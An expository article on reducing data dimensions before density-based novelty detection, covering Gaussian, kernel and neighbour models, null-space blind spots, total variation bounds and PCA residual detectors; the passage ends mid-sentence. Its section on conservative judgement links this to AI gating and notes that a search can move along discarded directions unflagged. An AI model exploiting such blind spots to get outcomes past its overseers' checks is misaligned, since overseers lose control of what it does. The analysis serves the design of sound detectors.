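# Dimensionality reduction before density-based novelty detection, and the novelty it discards

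## Density-based novelty detection and why data are reduced first

Novelty detection is a branch of statistics and machine learning. A program learns from examples of usual or acceptable items, called normal data, and flags new items that look unlike them, called novelties or anomalies. Banks use it to find suspicious card payments, factories to find damaged parts, and doctors to help with diagnosis. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, note that some writers distinguish novelties from anomalies, but the methods for detecting them are essentially the same, so the words can be used interchangeably.

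One practical reason to learn from normal data alone is that anomalies are rare and varied, so no collection of known anomalies covers every kind that may turn up. A model of normal data removes the need for such a collection, because anything far from the model counts as anomalous, including kinds of anomaly nobody anticipated.

Novelty detectors usually measure how unlike the normal examples an item is with a probability density, a function p(x) that is high where normal items are common and low where they are rare. The detector estimates p from the examples and gives each new item x a novelty score, such as −log p(x), that rises as the density falls. It flags items whose score reaches a threshold, and the items that score below the threshold make up the accept region. For a single measurement that follows a bell curve, a threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal items gives an accept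 region within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. With more measurements, the ideal accept region is the smallest one that holds the chosen share of normal items.

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags a normal item, and it commits a miss when it accepts an anomaly. Lowering the threshold shrinks the accept region, so the detector misses fewer anomalies but raises more false alarms. A designer can set the false alarm rate from normal data alone, by scoring normal examples held out from fitting and setting the threshold so that 95 percent of them score below it. *Density Estimation*, lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a version of this rule that holds for any distribution and sample size, provided that the next normal item comes from the same source as the earlier ones. There is no comparable rule for the miss rate, because it depends on which anomalies turn up,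 and normal data carry no information about that.

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random anomaly scores above a random normal item, so 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. Because AUROC averages over whichever anomalies the testers collected, it can be high even if the detector cannot tell one kind of anomaly from normal items. For example, a detector that ranks 95 of 100 test anomalies above every normal item, and does no better than chance on the other five, still has an AUROC of 97.5 percent.

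### Three density models

The simplest model is a Gaussian, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve. Fitting it takes only the mean μ of the normal data and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance,

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

which is distance from the mean with each direction measured in its own standard deviations, correlations included. Suppose two measurements have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean by ruler, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9, because the two measurements nearly always rise together. If the data really are Gaussian, M² follows a known distribution (chi-squared, with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions), and Rippel, Mertens and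 Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, use this to read off the threshold for whatever false alarm rate they will tolerate. At 5 percent the threshold in the example is about 2.4, so the detector accepts (2, 2) and flags (2, −2). The model's weakness is its shape. The accept region is always an ellipsoid, and if the normal data form two separate clusters it will take in the empty space between them.

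A kernel density estimate assumes no overall shape. It places a smooth lump of probability, of mass 1/n, on each of the n normal examples x₁, …, xₙ and adds the lumps up:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ h⁻ᵈ K(‖x − xᵢ‖ / h).

Here d is the number of dimensions, K is the shape of the lump, and h, the bandwidth, is its width. The estimate depends heavily on h but little on K. If h is too small, the estimate has a separate peak at every example, and if it is too large, separate clusters merge.

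The third model scores an item by its distance to the k-th nearest normal example, without estimating the density itself. A large distance means that few examples are nearby, which indicates low density. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019) also tests a variant that uses the average distance to all k nearest examples. *CDF Transform-and-Shift* (2018) identifies a characteristic failure of the method. Where normal items are tightly packed, an anomaly just outside the cluster may be closer to its neighbours than normal items in a sparser region are to theirs. No single threshold can then flag the anomaly and accept those normal items.

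### Why many dimensions defeat them

Kernel estimates and neighbour distances need examples near the item being tested, and in many dimensions there are hardly any. Dividing the range of each measurement into 10 intervals gives 10 cells for one measurement, 100 for two, and ten billion for ten. A million normal examples can occupy at most one in ten thousand of those ten billion cells. The rest are empty, and the detector cannot distinguish cells that normal items never enter from cells that are empty only because a million examples is too few.

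Smoothing across cells helps, up to a point. For densities with bounded second derivatives (roughly, those without sharp kinks), the mean squared error of the best estimator shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), and *Density Estimation* includes the theorem that no method can beat this rate across all such densities. The online chapter *The curse of dimensionality* converts the rate into sample sizes, leaving constants aside. Matching the accuracy of 100 examples in one dimension takes about 600 in three dimensions and over 60,000 in eight. Extending the calculation gives about 400,000 in ten dimensions and 4 billion in twenty. These are worst-case figures, but density estimation seems to fail at about the same point in practice. Dorigo, Fumanelli and colleagues (2021), in *RanBox*, a method for finding anomalies in particle-collision data, work with samples of a few thousand to a few hundred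 thousand. They report that density estimates become meaningless beyond about 12 to 15 dimensions because chance fluctuations in the counts overwhelm everything else.

Kernel estimates also degenerate because distances between random points in a high-dimensional space tend to become nearly equal. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) shows in a short derivation that the kernel score then becomes little more than squared distance from the mean, and so loses the local detail that justified the method.

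The Gaussian needs far less data because it pools all the examples into one mean and one covariance matrix, but the matrix grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With 1,000 measurements per example, it has 500,500 distinct entries. Rippel and colleagues note that the estimate becomes unstable once the number of dimensions is an appreciable fraction of the number of examples. When the dimensions outnumber the examples, the matrix has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. As an alternative to reducing the data, they blend the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix, a technique known as shrinkage.

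More examples would in principle solve all of these problems, but *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) describes one that remains even when the detector has the exact density. In its model, the normal data follow a Gaussian with d independent measurements of equal variance, and the anomalies differ only by a shift of size Δ in the first measurement. The score amounts to squared distance from the mean, which is a sum of d terms. The anomaly adds a fixed Δ² to that sum on average, while the random variation of the sum grows like √(2d). As d grows, the share of anomalies that the detector flags therefore falls towards its false alarm rate, with the difference shrinking like 1/√d. With a shift of three standard deviations and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the detector catches about 85 percent of the anomalies in one dimension, about half in ten, 16 percent in a hundred and under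 8 percent in a thousand.

Reiss and colleagues show something similar on a small medical dataset, with healthy patients as the normal data and diabetic patients as the anomalies. They ran a nearest-neighbour detector on one attribute and then added the others in order of relevance. The AUROC rose until the fourth attribute and fell with each of the remaining four. Ranking attributes by relevance requires some idea of what the anomalies look like, which is normally unavailable in novelty detection. Gu and colleagues used unlabelled data that already contained some anomalies. The k-th neighbour distance had an AUROC of about 98 percent on two datasets of 30 and 33 dimensions, but between 54 and 68 percent on four datasets of 500 to 4,970 dimensions. I would not attribute all of that difference to dimension.

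The datasets also differ in other ways. On one with 617 dimensions, a detector that compares each item's distance from its neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own neighbours scored 81 percent, while one that uses the distance alone scored 68 percent.

### The pipeline

The common response is to shorten the description before fitting the density. Many datasets invite this. As *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains, data often look high-dimensional while having a simple low-dimensional structure, either because many measurements are just noise or because the items lie close to a curve or surface within the larger space. The saving is large. By the sample-size formula above, going from twenty dimensions to five brings the requirement down from 4 billion examples to about 4,000. The steps are these:

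1. Centre and scale. From each measurement, subtract its mean over the normal data and divide by its standard deviation. Otherwise a measurement in large units, such as income in euros, would drown out one in small units, such as age in years.
2. Map each item from d numbers to a smaller number m. A linear map multiplies the item by a table of m rows and d columns, so that each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.
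3. Fit one of the density models to the m-dimensional descriptions of the normal data.
4. Score normal examples held back from the fitting, and set the threshold from the false alarm rate that the application can bear.
5. Pass each new item through the same scaling and the same map, score the result, and accept or flag the item.

Four kinds of map are widely used for the second step. Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which the normal data vary most. A random projection is a linear map chosen at random, independently of the data. A projection ensemble scores an item in many low-dimensional projections and combines the scores. An encoder is a neural network, or part of one, that turns an input into a shorter list of features.

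### Conservative judgement

Most applications use a detector to draw attention to something odd. A detector can also serve as a gate, which changes the balance between false alarms and missed novelties. Conservative judgement means accepting an outcome only if it resembles approved examples, and refusing the rest or referring them to a person.

*Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the aim as a simple boundary that admits as few instances as possible. Its example is a guessing game in which the answer is yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no for 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also admits −1 and astronomically large numbers. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is simple and more conservative, and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative still but slightly less simple. "Only 3, 5, 13 and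 19" admits the least, but it is just a list and excludes any new acceptable case.

A density detector can keep its boundary simple by using a Gaussian model or a kernel estimate with a wide bandwidth. It can keep the boundary tight by choosing the smallest region that holds a given share of the normal data.

Misses matter more than false alarms in this setting because a false alarm loses an acceptable outcome or takes up review time, while a miss lets an outcome that nobody approved go ahead. A commenter on the Arbital article reduces the idea to a simple classifier with a penalty a hundred times heavier for wrongly accepting than for wrongly refusing. (The commenter calls a wrong acceptance a "false positive", which is a miss in novelty detection.) The objection in another reply is that the examples may be ambiguous in ways their provider does not know about. That seems right, and it is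 a problem for any weighting scheme, because a penalty on misses can only act on the bad cases that somebody has supplied.

Reducing the data first makes this harder to notice. The fourth step of the pipeline resets the threshold to give the intended false alarm rate for whichever map the designer chooses, so results on normal data look equally good whether the map kept or dropped the important measurements. Dorigo and colleagues found that principal component analysis can drop a variable because it hardly varies in most of the data, even though that variable distinguishes a small anomalous group. Ruff and colleagues warn that compression by neural networks may create "blind spots". With a linear map, the accept region extends without limit in the directions the map ignores, so the detector accepts an item that is unusual only in those directions, however extreme it is. Proposals for conservative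 AI systems meet the same difficulty when, as in Taylor et al. (2016), they measure likeness to an approved state through a low-dimensional description.

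## What a projection makes undetectable

A detector that works on reduced data gives each item x a novelty score s(T(x)), where T is the map and the function s uses only the reduced description T(x). If two items a and b have the same description, they get the same score, so the detector accepts both or flags both, whatever the density model or threshold. For a given map, more normal examples don't help, because they can improve s but leave T(a) equal to T(b).

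### The accept region of a linear map

A linear map has the form T(x) = Ax, where A is an m-by-d table of weights. The vectors v that satisfy Av = 0 form the null space of A, which has at least d − m dimensions. When m is smaller than d, some of these vectors are non-zero, and they are the discarded directions. Since A(x + v) = Ax + Av = Ax, the items x and x + v have the same description, and so do x and x + 1000v. A map from 1,000 measurements to 20 has at least 980 independent discarded directions.

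The accept region in the original space is therefore a cylinder. For example, if m = 2 and the detector accepts every description inside some ellipse, the accepted items fill a region that has the ellipse as its cross-section and extends without limit along every discarded direction. A tighter density model shrinks the cross-section, but the region remains unbounded in those directions.

*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same algebra inside neural networks. A weight matrix with fewer outputs than inputs always has a null space, and adding a vector from that null space to a legitimate input doesn't change the network's output. The paper's detector measures the size of an input's null-space component and flags inputs where it is large. For a plain linear projection, the square of that size is the reconstruction error, which is useful because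 T(x) does not contain it.

With a nonlinear map, the items that share a description can form a curved and sometimes bounded set. If T(x) is the length of x, for instance, they form a sphere around the origin. The detector still cannot tell them apart, but with this map, limiting the accepted lengths also limits how far from the origin an accepted item can lie.

### An example in three directions

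Suppose the normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and vary independently in three directions, with standard deviations of 10, 3 and 0.1, and therefore variances of 100, 9 and 0.01. A map that keeps only the first two directions retains 109 of the 109.01 units of variance, or 99.99 percent, so the compression is nearly perfect by that measure.

The item (0, 0, 2) lies 20 standard deviations from the mean in the third direction, and the chance that a normal item lies that far out is below 10⁻⁸⁸. A Gaussian detector that uses all three directions flags it. After the reduction its description is (0, 0), which is the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0, the lowest possible score. The table compares the two detectors, each at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, which puts the threshold at 2.80 for three directions and 2.45 for two.

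| Item | Distance in three directions | Result | Distance in two directions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 3, 0.05) | 1.2 | accept | 1.1 | accept |
| (25, 0, 0) | 2.5 | accept | 2.5 | flag |
| (0, 0, 2) | 20 | flag | 0 | accept |
| (0, 0, 2000) | 20,000 | flag | 0 | accept |

The second row is a side effect of resetting the threshold. The reduced detector sums fewer sources of variation, so its threshold must be lower to keep the same false alarm rate. It therefore flags a mildly unusual item that the full detector accepts, yet it accepts the two items that are far more unusual.

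Scaling each measurement to a standard deviation of 1, the first step of the usual pipeline, would rule out such cases if the three directions were themselves the measurements, but combinations of scaled measurements can still vary by very different amounts. Suppose that two gauges measure the same pressure and their scaled readings have a correlation of 0.9999. The direction in which the readings rise together then has a variance of 1.9999, and the direction in which they disagree has a variance of 0.0001. Keeping only the first direction retains 99.995 percent of the variance. If one gauge then reads 1 and the other −1, each reading is unremarkable by itself, but the pair lies 141 standard deviations from the mean, entirely in the discarded direction.

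*Ignoring Distractors in the Absence of Labels* (2017) gives a more extreme case, in which normal items have variances of 80, 1 and 0 along three directions. Any variation in the third direction is new, but a rule that drops the directions of lowest variance drops that one first.

### The loss in terms of error rates

To see what a map costs for a whole class of anomalies, let P be the distribution of normal items and Q the distribution of anomalies of some kind. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one set of items:

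TV(P, Q) = max over sets R of |P(R) − Q(R)|.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical, and 1 when some set contains all of the anomalies and none of the normal items.

Total variation determines the smallest achievable sum of a detector's false alarm and miss rates, which is exactly 1 − TV(P, Q). A detector that flags the items in R has a false alarm rate of P(R) and a miss rate of 1 − Q(R). These add up to 1 − [Q(R) − P(R)], which is at least 1 − TV(P, Q). *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) includes a proof that a detector reaches this bound if it flags x whenever the density q(x) under the anomalies is at least the density p(x) under the normal data.

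Write P_T and Q_T for the distributions of the description T(x) when x comes from P and from Q. The data-processing inequality states that

TV(P_T, Q_T) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any set B of descriptions, and let R be the set of all items x with T(x) in B.
2. A description falls in B exactly when the item falls in R, so P_T(B) = P(R) and Q_T(B) = Q(R). Hence |P_T(B) − Q_T(B)| = |P(R) − Q(R)| ≤ TV(P, Q).
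3. This is true of every B, so it is true of the B that gives the largest difference on the left.

The reduced detector has fewer sets to choose from because, for each description, it can flag only sets that contain either all or none of the items sharing it. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove the inequality for f-divergences, a family of measures of difference. The family includes total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over items drawn from Q.

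In the three-direction example, suppose the anomalies are normal items shifted by 2 in the third direction. Before the reduction, the total variation between the normal and anomalous distributions is 2Φ(10) − 1, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal value falls below z. This is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ short of 1. A detector that flags every item whose third coordinate exceeds 1 almost never misses an anomaly or raises a false alarm. After the reduction, the anomalies have the same distribution as the normal items, so the total variation is 0 and the two error rates of any detector sum to 1. A detector with a false alarm rate of 5 percent therefore misses 95 percent of the anomalies, no better than flagging one item in twenty at random.

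Most reductions fall between these extremes, where total variation limits only the sum of the two error rates. If it is 0.9, the sum must be at least 10 percent, but this bound allows both 1 percent misses with 9 percent false alarms and the reverse. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) replaces the single condition with two based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one for each error rate. Separate conditions matter for a gate where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

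A designer who can model the anomalies of concern as a Gaussian can calculate the loss before building anything by comparing the total variation distance with and without the map. For a pure shift, the formula above is enough. For Gaussians that also differ in their covariances, earlier closed-form formulas gave the distance only to within a constant factor. *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava, 2025) gives an algorithm that reaches any chosen relative accuracy in time polynomial in the number of dimensions.

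### When a reduction loses nothing

The inequality may seem to conflict with the finding of Reiss and colleagues that extra measurements make detection worse. Since their anomalies differ only by a shift Δ in the first measurement, the ratio of the two densities, with standard deviations of 1, is

q(x)/p(x) = exp(Δx₁ − Δ²/2).

The other measurements cancel out, so the best rule uses x₁ alone. With a shift of three standard deviations and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, this rule catches 91 percent of the anomalies in any number of dimensions. The density detector gets worse with each added measurement because nothing in the normal data marks the first one as important. By the data-processing inequality, a reduction cannot improve on the best detector for a known Q. It can, however, bring a detector designed without knowing Q much closer to that best one, if it happens to keep the right measurement.

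A map T is sufficient for the pair P and Q when T(x) is enough to compute the ratio q(x)/p(x). *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) proves that a sufficient map preserves every divergence in a broad class. The ratio is itself a sufficient map, so reducing each item to a single number can preserve all of these divergences. Similarly, when a Gaussian has only two candidate means, *High-Dimensional Statistics* projects the data onto the plane through the origin and those means, however many dimensions the data has.

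Preserving total variation is a weaker property than sufficiency. A map that outputs only whether q(x) is at least p(x) preserves total variation, because the rule with the smallest sum of error rates needs only that comparison. But a designer who considers a miss a hundred times worse than a false alarm would want to flag x whenever q(x) is at least p(x)/100, and the map's output is not enough to apply that rule. By contrast, a map that preserves the Kullback–Leibler divergence must be sufficient, as *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* notes.

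A density detector can also fail when the map preserves total variation. Suppose every anomaly is exactly (0, 0, 2). Its description is then always (0, 0), a point that normal descriptions hit with probability zero. Total variation stays at 1, and a detector that flagged only (0, 0) would make no errors. But the density detector gives that point its lowest novelty score, so it accepts every anomaly.

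A many-to-one map T can be sufficient for one particular pair of normal and anomalous distributions, but no such map is lossless against every possible anomaly. Because T is many-to-one, there are two different items a and b with T(a) = T(b). If normal items are always a and anomalies always b, applying T reduces the total variation distance between the two distributions from 1 to 0. More generally, suppose each anomaly is made by replacing a normal item x with an item that has the same value of T but lies in a region that normal items never enter. The anomalies are then perfectly distinguishable from normal items before the reduction and have the same distribution as them after it. If T is linear, moving x far enough along a discarded direction usually produces such an anomaly.

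Strictly, the trouble comes from different items sharing a description, not from the description having fewer numbers. For example, alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives the single number 0.1324, from which both can be recovered. More generally, *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* uses the fact that a one-to-one map to the interval from 0 to 1 exists even for very complicated spaces. Such maps are useless for estimating densities, though, because they scatter neighbouring items. Practical reductions are nearly always continuous, meaning that small changes in the item make small changes in the description. A continuous map from a whole d-dimensional space to fewer than d numbers cannot be one-to-one.

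### The defence that data lie near a surface

Defenders of reduction can reply that real data do not fill the space. If the items lie close to a curve or surface with few dimensions, their positions on it seem to capture everything of interest, and the discarded directions contain only noise.

The premise is often true of the normal data, but it doesn't establish where anomalies fall, and one way an item can differ from the normal data is by lying off the surface. The three-direction example satisfies the premise well, since the normal items lie within a few tenths of a unit of a plane, yet the reduced detector still accepts (0, 0, 2). A closer fit to the surface makes the omission worse, because the smaller the apparent noise in the discarded direction, the easier it is to recognise a departure there. If the standard deviation in the third direction were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same item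 would lie 200 standard deviations out instead of 20.

Valla, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2025) simulated such a case in ten dimensions in *Abnormal component analysis*. They generated 1,000 points, 5 percent of them anomalies in a tight cluster, and placed the cluster along the direction in which the normal data vary least. Its centre was 1.25 times as far out, in Mahalanobis distance, as the most extreme normal point. The first two principal components did not reveal the cluster, and neither did independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions instead of those with the most variance. They chose the cluster's position to demonstrate this failure, so the simulation shows that it can happen but not how often.

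Dorigo and colleagues searched real data from a neutrino experiment for a group of 250 events of interest among 5,000. Their method looks for a region with unexpectedly many events. With all 50 measurements, the best region held 69 events, 49 of them from the group. After principal component analysis reduced the data to 40 dimensions, the best region held 73 events, only two of them from the group. With 30 dimensions, it held 75 events, none from the group. When they instead removed ten highly correlated measurements, which also leaves 40 dimensions, the best region held 98 events, 62 of them from the group. This suggests that what was discarded mattered more than how much. Dorigo and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because each run sampled only 10,000 of about 120 billion possible combinations of measurements.

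The defence does hold under the stronger premise that T is one-to-one on C, the set of all items that can occur, including anomalies. Each description T(x) then identifies a single item in C, so any detector on the original items has an exact counterpart on the descriptions, with the same two error rates. The inequality gives the same result. Neither applying T nor inverting it can increase total variation, so total variation must stay the same.

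Whether a detector can safely drop a redundant feature depends on how the records are produced. Suppose a laboratory records the percentages of three ingredients in a mixture. If it weighs two and calculates the third as 100 minus the other two, every record adds up to 100, and dropping the third figure loses nothing because anyone can recover it. If it weighs all three, normal records still add up to 100, give or take a small weighing error, but a faulty scale can produce a record of 40, 35 and 40 percent. A detector that drops the third figure will accept that record if the first two figures are ordinary. Normal records from the two procedures can look practically the same, so examining them cannot show whether the third figure is safe to drop.

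Even a one-to-one map can change which items a density detector flags. If a measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is flat and no value in that range is more novel than another. Squaring is one-to-one on that range, but the density of the square y is 1/(2√y), which is high near 0 and lowest at 1. A density detector applied to the squares flags values near 1, even though squaring loses no information. An invertible linear map avoids this because it multiplies every density by the same constant.

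The stronger premise is most credible when something outside the detector enforces it, such as a law of physics or an accounting identity. It is harder to defend when a search generates the items, because the search can move along discarded directions without raising the novelty score.

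## Principal components and reconstruction error

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to choose which directions a linear map keeps. It keeps the directions in which the normal data vary most. PCA also gives each item a reconstruction error, its squared distance from the kept subspace, which can reveal novelties in the discarded directions.

### Finding the components

PCA starts from centred and usually scaled data, and then takes four steps:

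1. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the normal data. The variance of the data along any unit vector v is vᵀΣv.
2. Find the unit vector v₁ with the largest variance. At the maximum, v₁ satisfies Σv₁ = λ₁v₁ for some number λ₁, so it is an eigenvector of Σ. The number λ₁ is its eigenvalue and equals the variance along v₁.
3. Find the direction of largest variance among those at right angles to v₁, and continue in this way until there are d directions, with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. These add up to the total variance of the measurements.
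4. Keep the first m directions, and describe each item x by the m coordinates yᵢ = vᵢᵀ(x − μ).

In the earlier example of two measurements with a correlation of 0.9, the first component is the direction (1, 1)/√2, in which they rise together, with variance 1.9. The second is (1, −1)/√2, in which they move apart, with variance 0.1. The item (2, −2) has y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 2.83. Dividing y₂² = 8 by 0.1 gives 80, and the square root of 80 is 8.9, which is the item's Mahalanobis distance. In general,

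M² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d.

Rotating the data onto all d components therefore loses nothing. The loss begins when m is smaller than d.

### Choosing how many to keep

Most designers pick the smallest m for which the kept components explain a chosen share of the variance,

(λ₁ + … + λₘ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

Common thresholds for the share of variance to keep are 90 and 99 percent. In the example with standard deviations of 10, 3 and 0.1, the first component explains 91.7 percent of the variance, so a 90 percent threshold keeps one direction and a 99 percent threshold keeps two.

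The share measures how well the kept components reproduce normal data. Huang, Sethu and Kandasamy (2016), in *A New Approach to Dimensionality Reduction for Anomaly Detection in Data Traffic*, object that the relevant structure is the difference between normal and observed traffic, which cannot be found from normal traffic alone. They add that the best number of components changes over time, and that detection is very sensitive to small changes in that number. Their method compares the covariance matrices of recent and normal traffic, looks for the largest angle between the leading components of the two, and keeps only as many components as it needs to estimate that angle. It requires a window of recent items, so it suits a stream of network traffic better than a gate that must judge outcomes one at a time.

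### Three detectors that share a name

"PCA anomaly detection" can mean scoring an item by its kept coordinates, by its reconstruction error, or by both. These detectors make different mistakes.

A detector on the kept coordinates fits a density to y₁, …, yₘ and ignores everything else. With a Gaussian density, its score is Hotelling's T-squared,

T² = y₁²/λ₁ + … + yₘ²/λₘ,

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance inside the kept subspace. Its threshold again comes from the chi-squared distribution, here with m degrees of freedom.

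A residual detector scores an item by its reconstruction error. Engineers call this Q or the squared prediction error (SPE):

Q = ‖x − μ‖² − (y₁² + … + yₘ²) = yₘ₊₁² + … + y_d².

The first form needs only the kept components and the length of the centred item, so Q takes little computation even when thousands of directions are discarded. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, introduced a method that separates a normal subspace from an anomalous one and looks for anomalies in the latter. Microsoft offered a PCA component in its Azure machine learning service, now deprecated, that used a normalised reconstruction error as the whole anomaly score.

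For Gaussian data, the threshold for Q depends on the discarded variances. Let φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ be the sums of their first, second and third powers, let h = 1 − 2φ₁φ₃/(3φ₂²), and let c be the normal quantile for the chosen false alarm rate (1.645 for 5 percent). The tutorial by Huang, Al-Azzawi and Brani (2014), *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection*, gives the threshold as

δ² = φ₁ [c√(2φ₂h²)/φ₁ + φ₂h(h − 1)/φ₁² + 1]^(1/h).

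In the three-direction example, the only discarded variance is 0.01, and the formula gives 0.0375. The exact value is 0.0384, so the approximation is good even with a single discarded direction.

A simple combined detector flags an item if either T² or Q exceeds its threshold. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5 percent, each score must have a false alarm rate of about 2.5 percent, which raises the thresholds from 5.99 to 7.35 for T² and from 0.0384 to 0.0500 for Q. The table shows the results of all three detectors on the running example, with two directions kept.

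| Item | T² | Q | Kept coordinates only | Residual only | Either one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 3, 0.05) | 1.25 | 0.0025 | accept | accept | accept |
| (50, 0, 0) | 25 | 0 | flag | accept | flag |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 4 | accept | flag | flag |
| (50, 0, 2) | 25 | 4 | flag | flag | flag |

The accept regions explain the pattern. The detector on the kept coordinates accepts an ellipse that reaches 24.5 units along the first direction and 7.3 along the second, with no limit along the third. The residual detector accepts a slab that extends 0.196 units either side of the kept plane, with no limit along the plane, so it accepts (5000, 0, 0) as readily as (50, 0, 0). Sun and Qin, in *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control*, draw both kinds of region as cylinders around different axes. The combined detector accepts only the overlap, which is the only bounded region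 of the three, a thin elliptical disc that reaches 27.1, 8.1 and 0.224 units from the centre.

Adding the squares of the two parts, each measured in its own standard deviations, gives the full squared Mahalanobis distance and changes the accepted region from a disc to an ellipsoid. This changes a few borderline decisions. For example, the item (23, 0, 0.19) is 2.3 standard deviations out in the first direction and 1.9 in the third. It passes both separate thresholds, but the sum of the squares, 8.9, exceeds the three-dimensional threshold of 7.81.

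Using the residual alone can be reasonable. Sun and Qin note that T² can rise because a plant has moved to a new operating point for ordinary reasons, whereas Q rises when the usual correlations between measurements break down. An engineer who often changes the operating point may accept missing large moves within the kept subspace in exchange for fewer false alarms. Missing those moves is a serious drawback for a gate that should admit only outcomes like the approved ones. If two gauges on a boiler both show a pressure 50 standard deviations above normal, their readings match, so the residual is zero.

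### Four kinds of point

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, plot the two measures against each other. The score distance, a robust version of √T², runs along the horizontal axis, and the orthogonal distance, √Q, runs up the vertical axis. A cutoff on each axis divides the items into four groups:

- Regular observations have small values of both, like (5, 3, 0.05).
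- Good leverage points have a large score distance and a small orthogonal distance, like (50, 0, 0).
- Orthogonal outliers have a small score distance and a large orthogonal distance, like (0, 0, 2).
- Bad leverage points have large values of both, like (50, 0, 2).

"Good" and "bad" describe a leverage point's effect on the fitted subspace. A good leverage point lies far out along the subspace and helps determine its position, but it may still be an outcome nobody would approve of.

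Bad leverage points in the training data can corrupt the fit. Ordinary PCA selects the directions of largest variance, and a few distant points can add enough variance to tilt the leading components towards them. If one percent of the supposedly normal examples in the running example lie at (0, 0, 40), the variance in the third direction rises from 0.01 to about 15.9, which exceeds the variance in the second. PCA with two components then keeps the first and third directions and discards the second. The item (0, 0, 2) now has a T² of about 0.16 and a Q of 0, so even the combined detector accepts it.

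Rousseeuw and Hubert show the same effect in real spectra from 180 archaeological glass vessels, measured at 750 wavelengths. With ordinary PCA, the outliers did not stand out in their plot because they had tilted the subspace towards themselves. A robust method, ROBPCA, revealed many bad leverage points and several orthogonal outliers. It is partly based on an estimator that searches for the subset of examples with the most compact covariance matrix and fits the model to that subset. The approach works only if most of the examples are sound.

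### How large a fault must be

Engineers often know which faults they fear, such as a drifting sensor, and can calculate whether a residual detector would notice them. Write the faulty item as

x = x* + fξ,

where x* is the item without the fault, ξ is a unit vector in the direction of the fault, and f is its size. Let ξ̃ be the part of ξ that lies in the discarded directions. If ξ̃ = 0, the fault leaves Q unchanged, so no value of f makes it detectable. Dunia and Qin (1998), in *Subspace Approach to Multidimensional Fault Identification and Reconstruction*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for detecting faults from the squared prediction error. For a fault in a single direction, a sufficient condition is

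f > 2δ/‖ξ̃‖,

where δ² is the threshold for Q. The argument is short:

1. The discarded part of x is the discarded part of x* plus fξ̃.
2. By the triangle inequality, its length is at least f‖ξ̃‖ minus the length of the discarded part of x*.
3. If the detector would have accepted x*, that second length is at most δ. The result therefore exceeds δ whenever f‖ξ̃‖ exceeds 2δ.

The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which normal variation cancels part of the fault. Smaller faults may still trigger an alarm, depending on where x* lies.

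In the running example δ is 0.196, so the detector is certain to flag any shift of more than 0.39 in the third direction. A shift tilted one degree from the first direction towards the third must exceed 22 to be certain of being flagged. No size guarantees a flag for a shift exactly along the first direction.

The same reasoning works for T², with each kept direction measured in its own standard deviations. The threshold is 2.45 standard deviations, so detection is guaranteed for shifts larger than twice that, 4.9 standard deviations, which is 49 units along the first direction. A shift of 50 in that direction therefore triggers an alarm from any starting point the detector would accept. Since every non-zero ξ has a part in the kept directions, the discarded ones or both, a combined detector will flag a fault in any direction if the fault is large enough.

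Correlated measurements can make the residual very sensitive. For the two pressure gauges with a correlation of 0.9999, the discarded direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, so δ is 0.0196. If one gauge drifts, ‖ξ̃‖ is 0.71, and the residual detector is certain to detect a drift of 0.055 standard deviations of that gauge's reading. It cannot detect a drift that affects both gauges equally, because ξ̃ is then 0.

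Sun and Qin use the condition to examine whether better control of a plant can make its faults easier to detect. Reducing normal variation along the fault direction lowers the fault size needed for reliable detection. In one simulation, the general guarantee requires a shift of 5.12, and a minimum-variance controller lowers this to 4.56. At a shift of 4.56, the detector flagged 94.3 percent of 300 faulty samples under the original controller and 97.7 percent under the minimum-variance one. These calculations all require specifying ξ, so they can validate a detector for a list of anticipated faults but not for novelties in general.

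### Pooling the discarded variances

The full Mahalanobis distance needs a separate variance for every discarded direction, and these estimates are unreliable when examples are few. Moghaddam and Pentland (1995), in *Probabilistic Visual Learning for Object Detection*, replace them all with a single number ρ. Their score is

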